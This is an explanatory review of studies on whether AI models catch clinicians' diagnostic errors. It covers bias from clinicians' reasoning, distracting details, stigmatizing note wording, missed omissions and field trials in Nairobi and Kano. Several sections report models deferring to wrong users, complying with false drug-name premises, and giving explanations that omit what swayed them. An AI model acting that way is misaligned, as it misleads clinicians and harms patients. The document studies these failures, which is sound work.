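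Lopez and colleagues first tried running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, and in ten configurations none remained. A clinician who would otherwise see a single answer would notice a smaller reduction, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared in only one run. The filter removes a step that would appear in 40% of single answers, but it keeps one that would appear in 60% of them, so the clinician now sees that step every time. After filtering, GPT-4o still returned 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps and Llama 3.3 70B returned 33.3%. The filter also removed an average of 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps.

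Their other remedy was to add a few sentences before the clinician's reasoning, saying that he wasn't confident and suspected he had made errors. They tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting. Misleading reasoning no longer reduced how often any of the three listed the correct diagnosis, and expert reasoning still helped. A prompt that described the user as inexperienced and prone to mistakes had a similar effect. But neither change did much to help GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash rank the correct diagnosis first, and neither reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. It repeated 40.7% of these at least once without the changes, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

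The inserted sentences also asked the model to do its own unbiased analysis and not to let the clinician's reasoning affect it, so the admission of doubt may not account for all of the improvement. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) provides some separate evidence that tone matters, reporting that wrong opinions reduced accuracy more when they were worded confidently than when they were worded tentatively. The inserted sentences didn't make the models ignore the clinician, because then the gain from expert reasoning would have disappeared too.

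A doctor who is confidently wrong won't say he is unsure. But a hospital could add the same sentences to everything its clinicians submit, and these results suggest it would lose little by doing so when the clinicians are right.

Prompts helped less with the models Zuo and colleagues tested. Telling the models to look out for the patient's bias helped GPT-3.5 Turbo by 7.8 points but made Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini slightly worse. Asking them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

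Zuo and colleagues had more success when they split the work between two models. One of the six original models talked to the patient, and then o1-mini, a 2024 model designed for reasoning, read the transcript and made the diagnosis. With the biased patient, this raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the six models, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a point.

Much of that gain came from o1-mini being the better diagnostician, since the arrangement also raised accuracy with the unbiased patient. The biased patient still reduced accuracy by between 5.5 and 14.8 points when o1-mini worked from the other models' transcripts, compared with only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%, when o1-mini conducted the consultations itself. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models had reinforced the patient's account while taking the history, which left o1-mini with a slanted record.

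## Can a model spot a mistake hidden in the case description?

The breathless woman does have heart failure, so the words "known heart failure" belong in her note, but they are also the words most likely to distract a reader from the clot. A case description can therefore mislead a model even when the clinician states no opinion. It can also mislead through its tone, or because a finding is false or missing.

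### True facts that mislead

In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT the written cases from five earlier experiments in which researchers had tried to mislead 265 Dutch medical residents, most of them in their first or second year of training. Each of the 42 cases came from a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis.

Three of the experiments tested case-intrinsic bias, which comes from misleading material inside the case description. In one, the researchers added salient distracting features, which are facts that strongly suggest a diagnosis but are irrelevant to the patient's problem. For example, they added to a stomach cancer case that the patient smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis, and had a father who had had a stomach ulcer. Some residents diagnosed an ulcer. In the other two experiments, the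 patient was aggressive, distrustful or otherwise difficult.

The other two experiments tested situational bias, which comes from something outside the case, such as a similar patient seen earlier. Residents first judged a suggested diagnosis for another patient or assessed a Wikipedia page about a disease. They then diagnosed patients who seemed to have that disease but had a different one. ChatGPT got the same tasks in the same order.

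| Misleading material | Residents without it | Residents with it | GPT-4 without it | GPT-4 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting facts at the start of the case | 54% | 39% | 58% | 25% |
| Distracting facts at the end of the case | 54% | 44% | 58% | 34% |
| Difficult patient (2017, first experiment) | 51% | 41% | 63% | 50% |
| Difficult patient (2017, second experiment) | 64% | 54% | 67% | 50% |
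| Similar patient seen earlier | 55% | 39% | 75% | 75% |
| Wikipedia page read earlier | 70% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

Misleading material inside the case lowered accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points for the residents, 21 for GPT-4 and 9 for the older GPT-3.5. Situational bias lowered the residents' accuracy by 15 points but didn't affect GPT-4's, even when the researchers told it to keep the earlier cases in mind.

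These results come from old models and few cases. The similar-patient experiment had eight cases to diagnose and the Wikipedia experiment had four, so they are weak evidence that a model is immune to situational bias. The results also don't show that GPT-4 was easier to mislead than the residents, because the differences between them in the three case-intrinsic experiments were not statistically significant.

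The distinction between situational and case-intrinsic bias still matters for whether a model's errors are independent of the doctor's. If a doctor suspects heart failure because he treated a case of it an hour ago, that earlier case doesn't directly influence a model that reads only the current note. But his expectation may affect how he examines the patient and what he writes, as it seems to have done for the radiologists in Norman and colleagues' experiments. A situational bias may therefore have become a case-intrinsic one by the time the model reads the note. Schmidt and colleagues couldn't observe this, because their vignettes had the same text whether or not a similar case came first.

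Searching for errors would not have helped with the stomach cancer case, because nothing in it was false. Long-term use of these painkillers can cause ulcers, so the added facts gave readers a good reason to think an ulcer somewhat more likely. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from reasonable judgements that turned out to be wrong.

For a hospital, though, the effect on the catch rate is the same. If GPT-4's errors had otherwise been unrelated to the residents', it would have caught 58% of their mistakes on the plain cases and 25% on those that opened with distracting facts. The true value of the second figure could be lower, because ChatGPT sometimes gave the diagnosis the distracting facts suggested.

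In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied why such facts might do more harm at the start of a case. They gave 12 vignettes of this kind to 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates. One described a lawyer with cirrhosis of the liver whose prostate cancer surgery five years earlier tempted students to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer. The average accuracy score was 0.27 without distracting facts, 0.17 with them at the end and 0.11 with them at the start, although the last two did not differ significantly. The share of answers that matched the distraction rose from 13% to 33% when the distracting facts came first. Students also read those cases faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49.

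Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis early with little thought for the alternatives. They acknowledge that the students may instead have read on only to confirm their first idea. Students were told to work as quickly as possible and that a first impression is often correct, which probably exaggerated the effect. GPT-4 also did worse when the distracting facts came first, but perhaps for another reason. Either way, real notes tend to open with the patient's history, so the breathless woman's heart failure will usually come before anything about her legs.

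### One detail about a trip

More recent models can be very sensitive to a single true detail. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar tested 22 models available in June 2026 on 100 short cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in one detail, such as travel, work or family history. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the most probable of the four listed diagnoses is an ordinary respiratory infection. The second version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which raises the possibility of malaria.

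Forty-seven clinicians and medical students answered questions on 21 of the cases. They chose the diagnosis suggested by the added detail 28% of the time when the detail was included, up from 2% when it was left out. The models' rate rose from 1% to 85%. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than the rest, but their rate still rose from nearly zero to 59%.

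The gap between models and people may not be this wide. The detail seems to have had an unusually large effect in the 21 cases. Across all 100, the three strongest models chose the hinted diagnosis 23% of the time without the detail and 51% with it, a rise of 28 points instead of 59. The clinicians didn't see the other 79 cases. Nadkarni and Omar also switched off the models' reasoning. When Lopez and colleagues tested models, reasoning reduced the effect of misleading opinions on some of them.

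The answer key is open to question too. No test confirmed what the invented patients had, so the "correct" diagnosis is a judgement about which one is most probable. Nadkarni and Omar support this judgement by noting that the human participants agreed with it 86% of the time, but that figure comes from the versions without the detail. Agreement fell to 55% when the detail was included. And although malaria may not be the most probable diagnosis, a doctor who hears about the trip should still test for it, so a checker that mentions it is useful.

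When Nadkarni and Omar told the models to give priority to common causes and the whole presentation, the three strongest chose the hinted diagnosis only 26% of the time. The detail no longer reduced Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy (75.0% with it, 74.8% without). An instruction to watch for rare and serious diseases raised the rate of hinted diagnoses to 73%. Neither instruction suits every patient. Heart failure is the common cause of breathlessness in a woman known to have it, so the first instruction, which helped with the traveller, could make a model more likely to miss her clot.

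A doctor can't rely on the model's explanation to reveal what influenced its answer. In a sample of answers to the versions with the added detail, 59% of the explanations mentioned that detail. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) points out that a cue may affect a model's answer even if the model never mentions it. The paper also distinguishes finding factual errors in a note from identifying what influenced a decision. A model could find factual errors and still be misled by the lawyer's prostate cancer.

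### The tone of the note

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether stigmatizing language in clinical notes changes the treatment that models recommend. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases in each with wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. They kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same. For example, the neutral wording for a man with sickle cell disease is that he "still has 10/10 pain", and the stigmatizing wording is that he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

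Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans for each patient. For the man in pain, the options ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a large dose of a strong opioid. All nine tended to choose less intensive care after the stigmatizing notes, although the size of the shift varied widely between models and conditions. Even one stigmatizing sentence produced a significant change, and more sentences produced a larger one. Expressions of doubt had the greatest effect on treatment.

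The scoring gave full marks to the most comprehensive plan, although more intensive care isn't always better. Still, two notes that contain the same facts should lead to the same recommendation, whatever the writer's attitude. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which physicians who read stigmatizing notes also treated patients less aggressively. A second doctor and a model could therefore both undertreat the man because of how someone else worded his note.

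Some of the substitutions changed the clinical findings as well as the tone. For example, "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" became "poor effort with range of motion testing", which omits the patient's discomfort and implies that the patient didn't try. A reader who sees only the second version can't recover the original finding, just as a reader who sees only "swelling of both ankles" can't tell that the left calf was swollen. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the altered findings.

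Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the worst-affected model for each condition. Longer reasoning reduced the shift but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, even though the prompt defined the kinds of wording to remove. Apparently the models often failed to identify the phrases that were influencing them.

### What can give a mistake away

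No reader can detect a false statement that fits everything else in the note, but a mistaken note often contains a clue. Two entries may contradict each other, such as when the doctor records swelling of both ankles but a nurse has already written that the left calf is larger. A value may be implausible. The findings may not support the conclusion, as when the doctor diagnoses a flare-up of heart failure in a woman whose lungs are clear and whose weight hasn't changed. The note may also lack a finding that any careful examination of a breathless patient would include.

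Models can be very good at finding contradictions. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports on a study by Peter May and colleagues, who planted errors such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and discordant laboratory values in synthetic discharge summaries for cancer patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, while oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found 35.6%. False positives remain a concern, but the article gives no rate for them.

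A planted error is easier to find than many real ones. The researcher changes one item and leaves the rest of the document correct, so a careful reader can check the item against the rest. A doctor who believes a wrong diagnosis may write the whole note to fit it, from the history to the drug orders, leaving no obvious conflict.

Detection rates are lower when the model has less to compare. MEDEC is a collection of clinical texts that come with no separate record of what really happened. Some of the texts contain one error, which physicians have labelled. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 300 of them to test a GPT-family model with its reasoning switched off. At a threshold where the model wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it found 51.3% of the faulty ones. This test is closer to the position of an AI that has only a doctor's note,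 although stronger models that reason before answering might do considerably better.

An implausible value should be easier to spot, because a reader needs only general medical knowledge. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose smart ring recorded a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute. A physician would reply that the reading is probably wrong, since a person with that heart rate would be unresponsive. In the paper's illustration, the chatbot accepts the number and suggests going to the emergency room. Professional wording may make false content harder to question. Researchers at Mount Sinai inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the nine models they tested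 frequently repeated the false advice.

When the findings don't support any of the available conclusions, a model should decline to choose. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested this by removing the correct option from medical exam questions and telling five models that they could abstain. The models still picked a wrong answer about 70% of the time. A safety prompt reduced this to 48%, and for four of the five models it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only about one percentage point. These results, like those from Guo and colleagues' "none of the above" questions, suggest that models are worse at rejecting every proposed diagnosis than at choosing between a right one and a wrong one.

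### Finding what isn't there

Missing findings are harder to detect than false ones. Fox and colleagues studied this with LLM judges, which are models that grade text. The judges read notes drafted by AI scribes alongside transcripts of the consultations and looked for problems. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each containing a corrected note and a copy with a single fact removed, added or altered. A removed fact might be an allergy to an antibiotic, or tenderness that points to an inflamed gallbladder.

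The main measure was how often the judge gave the faulty note a worse score than the correct version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight ways of instructing the judge, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In real use there is no correct copy of the note to compare with, and performance on single notes was poor. Two of the eight versions flagged just over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the notes without one. Rewording the prompt, asking for a score instead of a verdict and combining the results of eight attempts did not produce a usable detector. A judge from the Gemini family did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at finding added and altered facts than omissions.

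Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to catch because they leave no text for the model to examine. A model judging a note can compare a false drug dose with the transcript, but asking it whether anything is missing gives it nothing specific to look for. So they had a model list the important facts in the transcript before it saw the note, then check whether the note contained each one. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. When a single long prompt told the model to follow the same procedure, and the model had time to reason, it caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

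Even the better method missed more than six in ten. The choice of facts to check also matters, because a good note deliberately leaves out a lot. A simpler version that checked about 62 facts per consultation reported something missing in 98.7% of the complete notes. None of the practical methods worked well when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note.

People may not be better at this than models. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, which suggests that the large difference between the two may be peculiar to models. The comparison is loose because the texts and tasks differed. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems. The main tests were run with the models'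 reasoning switched off to match the cost limits of commercial use.

All these judges had a transcript. An AI that reads only the breathless woman's note has no record of what was said, so it would have to work out from medical knowledge what the note should contain. It might still help if the model first listed the findings that distinguish a clot from heart failure, such as a swollen calf, recent surgery or pain on breathing in, and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest it would work better than asking the model in general terms whether the note is complete.

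### When the model could have known better

A model may also repeat a falsehood that it can identify in another setting. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on drugs with two names, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests. The researchers then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs, along the lines of "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, but still fewer than half.

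Telling the models they were allowed to refuse raised the rejection rate to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o. When the prompt also reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs, both models rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. So they seem to have had the knowledge but not used it to check the question. The oncology task was different because May and colleagues had asked the models to look for errors. A doctor who wants a diuretic dose hasn't asked for an error check, so a model's error-detection score may not predict much about how it will handle his request.

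The reminder is hard to use in general because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of false requests with suitable refusals. This raised its rejection rate for similar requests about cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, and the training carried over to requests about writers and singers. The training probably had a drawback, because the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests.

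Newer models may notice a false premise and still answer the question. Sambara and colleagues collected 1,103 Reddit questions in which patients had assumed something false or unsafe and a physician had redirected them. They put such questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models often answered the question as asked, even when they also pointed out the problem. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from her red toe. She needs to see a doctor urgently because she could have a serious infection. GPT-5 warns her not to remove the splinter if the toe is red, and then tells her how to approach it safely.

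The standard was strict: any instructions for removing the splinter counted as accommodation, even alongside advice to get emergency care. GPT-5 also did the grading, although it agreed with physicians on 93% of the labels they checked. The questions came from patients, and a clinician may be better able to pick out the warning. But a doctor who asks for a diuretic dose could get the same kind of answer, a sentence about pulmonary embolism and then the dose. A test that counted the warning as catching the mistake wouldn't account for the possibility that the doctor reads only the dose.

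## Does AI support reduce errors when clinicians supply the input?

Models often miss what a note leaves out, but when one does flag a gap, the clinician can usually fill it because the patient is still in the room. The best evidence that this helps comes from Penda Health in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult checks notes as clinicians type them.

### Forty thousand visits in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits at 15 Penda clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then practise under supervision for one. Penda randomly gave half of those at each clinic access to the tool. The 57 with access handled 20,589 of the visits in the study and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The paper gives a total of 39,849, slightly more than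 these add up to.)

The tool ran whenever a clinician finished typing in a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or drugs, and moved on. The record system then sent everything entered so far to GPT-4o, which returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concern. Yellow put a bell on the screen that the clinician could ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then leave the record unchanged. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have received.

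To measure errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and examination, 10% fewer in their choice of tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. For diagnosis, that is about one fewer error in every 18 visits. The result for tests was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

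In February, the reduction in diagnostic errors had been only 6%, which could have been due to chance. Clinicians had the tool by then but often didn't act on its red alerts. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

The physicians also marked specific faults in each record:

| Fault | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult |
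|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Relevant examination findings missing | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| Key tests missing | 36.5% | 32.9% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Main diagnosis too specific for the evidence | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Inappropriate drugs prescribed | 59.4% | 52.3% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except those for over-specific and missing additional diagnoses. An over-specific diagnosis can record a suspicion as fact, so it would be useful to know whether the tool prevents it. Over-specific diagnoses fell by 2.8 percentage points, almost as much as wrong diagnoses, so the tool may well help, but the study can't confirm it. The biggest improvements were in the history and examination. However, almost six in ten records lacked key history even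 when the clinician had the tool, so the model was usually checking an incomplete account.

Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the tool's last response about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A clinician who treats green as confirmation will be wrong fairly often. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. The physicians gave their two lowest scores for tests only when a useful test was missing, so the similar error rate across colours fits the evidence that models have trouble detecting omissions.

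### How a checker can improve its own input

Korom and colleagues reproduce the record of a ten-month-old with three days of loose stools. A yellow alert flagged that the note didn't give the stools' frequency or amount. The clinician added that they came every four to six hours, in small amounts, and weren't watery, so any later check had a fuller note to work from.

Michigan Public (2026) gives a more serious example. A clinical officer thought an infant just had a cold, but a yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his recorded heart rate was high. That one number was enough to prompt an examination, in which she heard a whoosh in his chest. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

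Prompts like these can raise the catch rate even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve. In the earlier invented example, 60 of a clinician's 100 errors were already in the input, and the model caught 20% of those and 90% of the rest. Suppose prompts lead the clinician to find and record the missing facts in 15 of the 60 cases, but he keeps his wrong diagnosis in each. The model now has what it needs in 55 cases instead of 40, so the overall catch rate rises from 48% to 58.5%. In practice, some clinicians would also correct themselves once they had the new fact.

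But a model's questions may follow from the diagnosis the note already suggests. According to the alert about loose stools, the missing details mattered for judging dehydration in a child with gastroenteritis. For the breathless woman, a similar alert might prompt the clinician to record whether she sleeps propped up on pillows. The answer would add detail to her note but wouldn't make a clot easier to suspect.

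Penda also had to limit the number of prompts. In early testing, missing history set off too many red alerts. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked, so the developers made the threshold for these alerts more lenient. They kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

Clinicians seem to have learned from the prompts they did get. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among those without it, the share stayed between 45% and 50%.

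Three of the 12 safety reports that Penda's staff filed during the study concerned visits with too little history or documentation. The tool could not have changed the outcome in those three, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left too early. But two of the three clinicians didn't have access to the tool, and its prompts might have helped them record more.

### Better care or better notes?

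The physicians who graded the Penda visits never saw the patients. They gave the lowest score to a diagnosis that was missing, inappropriate or "unsupported by documented findings". The breathless woman's doctor would probably have scored well for diagnosing heart failure after writing "swelling of both ankles". A doctor who correctly diagnosed a clot might have scored badly for writing only two lines.

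An example with invented numbers shows how this could create an apparent benefit. Suppose clinicians get 30 of 100 diagnoses wrong, and the notes for 20 of those fit the wrong diagnosis. Graders notice only the other 10. They also mark 10 correct diagnoses as wrong because the notes are too thin to support them, so they count 20 errors. If an AI tool then gets clinicians to write fuller notes for five of those correct diagnoses, the count falls to 15, a 25% reduction, although every patient has the same diagnosis as before.

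Fuller notes can also hide a benefit. If the tool gets clinicians to record a finding that contradicts the diagnosis for five of the 20 hidden errors, but they don't change the diagnosis, graders will notice five more errors and the count will go back up to 20. Those notes are still more useful to the next reader than they were before.

The Penda results may be inflated. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Penda was also ranking clinicians by their unresolved red alerts, and a quick way to clear an alert about a missing examination is to type in a normal result. The study doesn't show that anyone did this, but clinicians elsewhere have documented findings that nobody observed. Physician graders found 32% fewer history errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while GPT-4.1 found 46% and 22% fewer. The clinicians had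 been revising their notes in response to a similar model, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reductions could be an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

The drop in inappropriate prescriptions is harder to attribute to the wording of the notes. The graders judged the drugs against those notes, but the patients did leave with different medicines. In one case, the clinician withdrew an antibiotic from a toddler with diarrhoea after a red alert. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each patient (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), though they may have spent some of the extra time typing.

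The safety reports provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of a note. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The software, running without displaying its alerts, had logged several red ones calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died despite red alerts, which the clinician may never have seen because the display was unreliable in the first weeks. In both cases, the clinician had entered enough information for the model to flag the danger, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

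About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who hadn't (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

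### Asking a physician who saw the patient

Having someone else examine the same patient is a better way to separate care from notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this method at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each of 660 patients and wrote a note with a diagnosis and a plan. An LLM commented on the note, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.

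Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error, the order of the plans was random for only the last 491 patients, so the researchers used only those patients' ratings. They also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered the tests. Academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 patients.

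After receiving the LLM's advice, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes and the prescription in 54%. In 95% of visits, they said that the LLM had helped them provide better care. The on-site physicians saw little improvement, finding an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. In both versions, 43% of plans missed a diagnosis that needed treatment. The share with a missing drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

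Academic reviewers saw much more improvement than the on-site physicians did in the same 59 patients' plans:

| Change after the LLM's advice, in percentage points | Academic reviewers | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

Only the reviewers' results were statistically significant. The two groups also disagreed about individual plans. Abaluck and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was below 0.06 for short-term harm and about 0.3 for long-term harm.

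These results suggest that reading the record can make AI advice look more useful than it is, but they aren't conclusive. With so few patients, the physicians' ratings are compatible with a fall in errors of up to 13 points. The researchers had also picked patients whose original plan the physician considered very harmful, or whose two plans the physician rated very differently. The reviewers had the on-site physician's notes and the test results as well as the health worker's account.

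Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's advice changed these patients' plans, and the academic reviewers saw more benefit in the changes than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the physicians had met the patients and may have had reason to doubt that the treatment would work.

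The laboratory tests, a more objective standard, identified 79 cases of the three conditions. The health workers' original plans had omitted the relevant test in 60 of them. After the LLM's advice, the health workers added the test in two of those 60 cases and dropped it in one of the other 19. The researchers had told the model to recommend tests only when they were critical, which may partly explain why so few were added. But the on-site physicians, who had examined the patients, did no better, omitting the relevant test in 63 of the 79 cases. Most of these were cases of anaemia, which can cause little more than tiredness, so a second person who sees the patient may not suspect it either.

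Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor input explained the LLM's limited usefulness. They replaced the health worker's history and examination findings with the physician's, kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan, and asked the LLM for advice again. They then used another model, GPT-5, to assess whether each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's.

The LLM's advice about laboratory tests improved when it had the physician's findings. Recommendations that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would take it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The advice about drugs barely changed. Across all categories, the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

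Poor findings therefore seem to account for only a small part of the problem in Kano. The experiment may understate their importance, because the physician's notes could be incomplete too, and the input still included the health worker's diagnosis, which could have influenced the model. But the experiment shows that a hospital can't assume better notes alone will make a model's advice good.

The Kano results also show how much self-correction depends on the clinician. The health workers acted on about a fifth of the LLM's recommendations about the history and examination, which averaged 1.16 per patient, and on nearly half of its recommendations about drugs and tests. They weren't responsible for the patients' treatment, so they had less reason than Penda's clinicians to go back and ask another question.

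### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu and colleagues ran their randomized trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, just after the study by Korom and colleagues ended. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, and experts decided which events counted. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

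Results were more favourable when experts assessed the notes. According to Epocrates, they reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the results for treatment plans and completeness were similar. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on this kind of result.

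Agweyu and colleagues also counted specific decisions, which depend less on how well a note reads. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, and clinicians without it did so in 5.5%. Those with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to identify malnutrition in young children. None of these differences was significant, and some of the groups were small.

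Some of the potential benefit may have been lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the model's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

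The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the clinician writes, so only a large improvement in diagnosis would noticeably change the number of treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

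### Complete cases and incomplete descriptions

Research outside Kenya and Nigeria also points to modest gains. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians. Access to an LLM raised their accuracy by a fifth of a standard deviation, which would put the average assisted physician ahead of about 58% of unassisted ones. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarizes a review of 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general. The review found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but that clinicians and AI rarely make full use of each other's strengths.

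In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the model alone. Documentation improved, but the rate of factual errors remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%, which is another reason not to take a better-looking note as proof of better care. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain, and call for trials in real clinical work.

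In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a model barely raised physicians' scores, although the model did much better on its own. The physicians and the model worked from the same written cases, so missing findings can't explain the gap. A model's score on complete cases can therefore overestimate its value to a clinician even when the notes contain no mistakes.

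In the randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people did worse with a model's help than the model did alone, partly because they often left relevant details out of their descriptions. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* comments that clinicians diagnose from unstructured and incomplete information every day and are still better than models at real-world triage.

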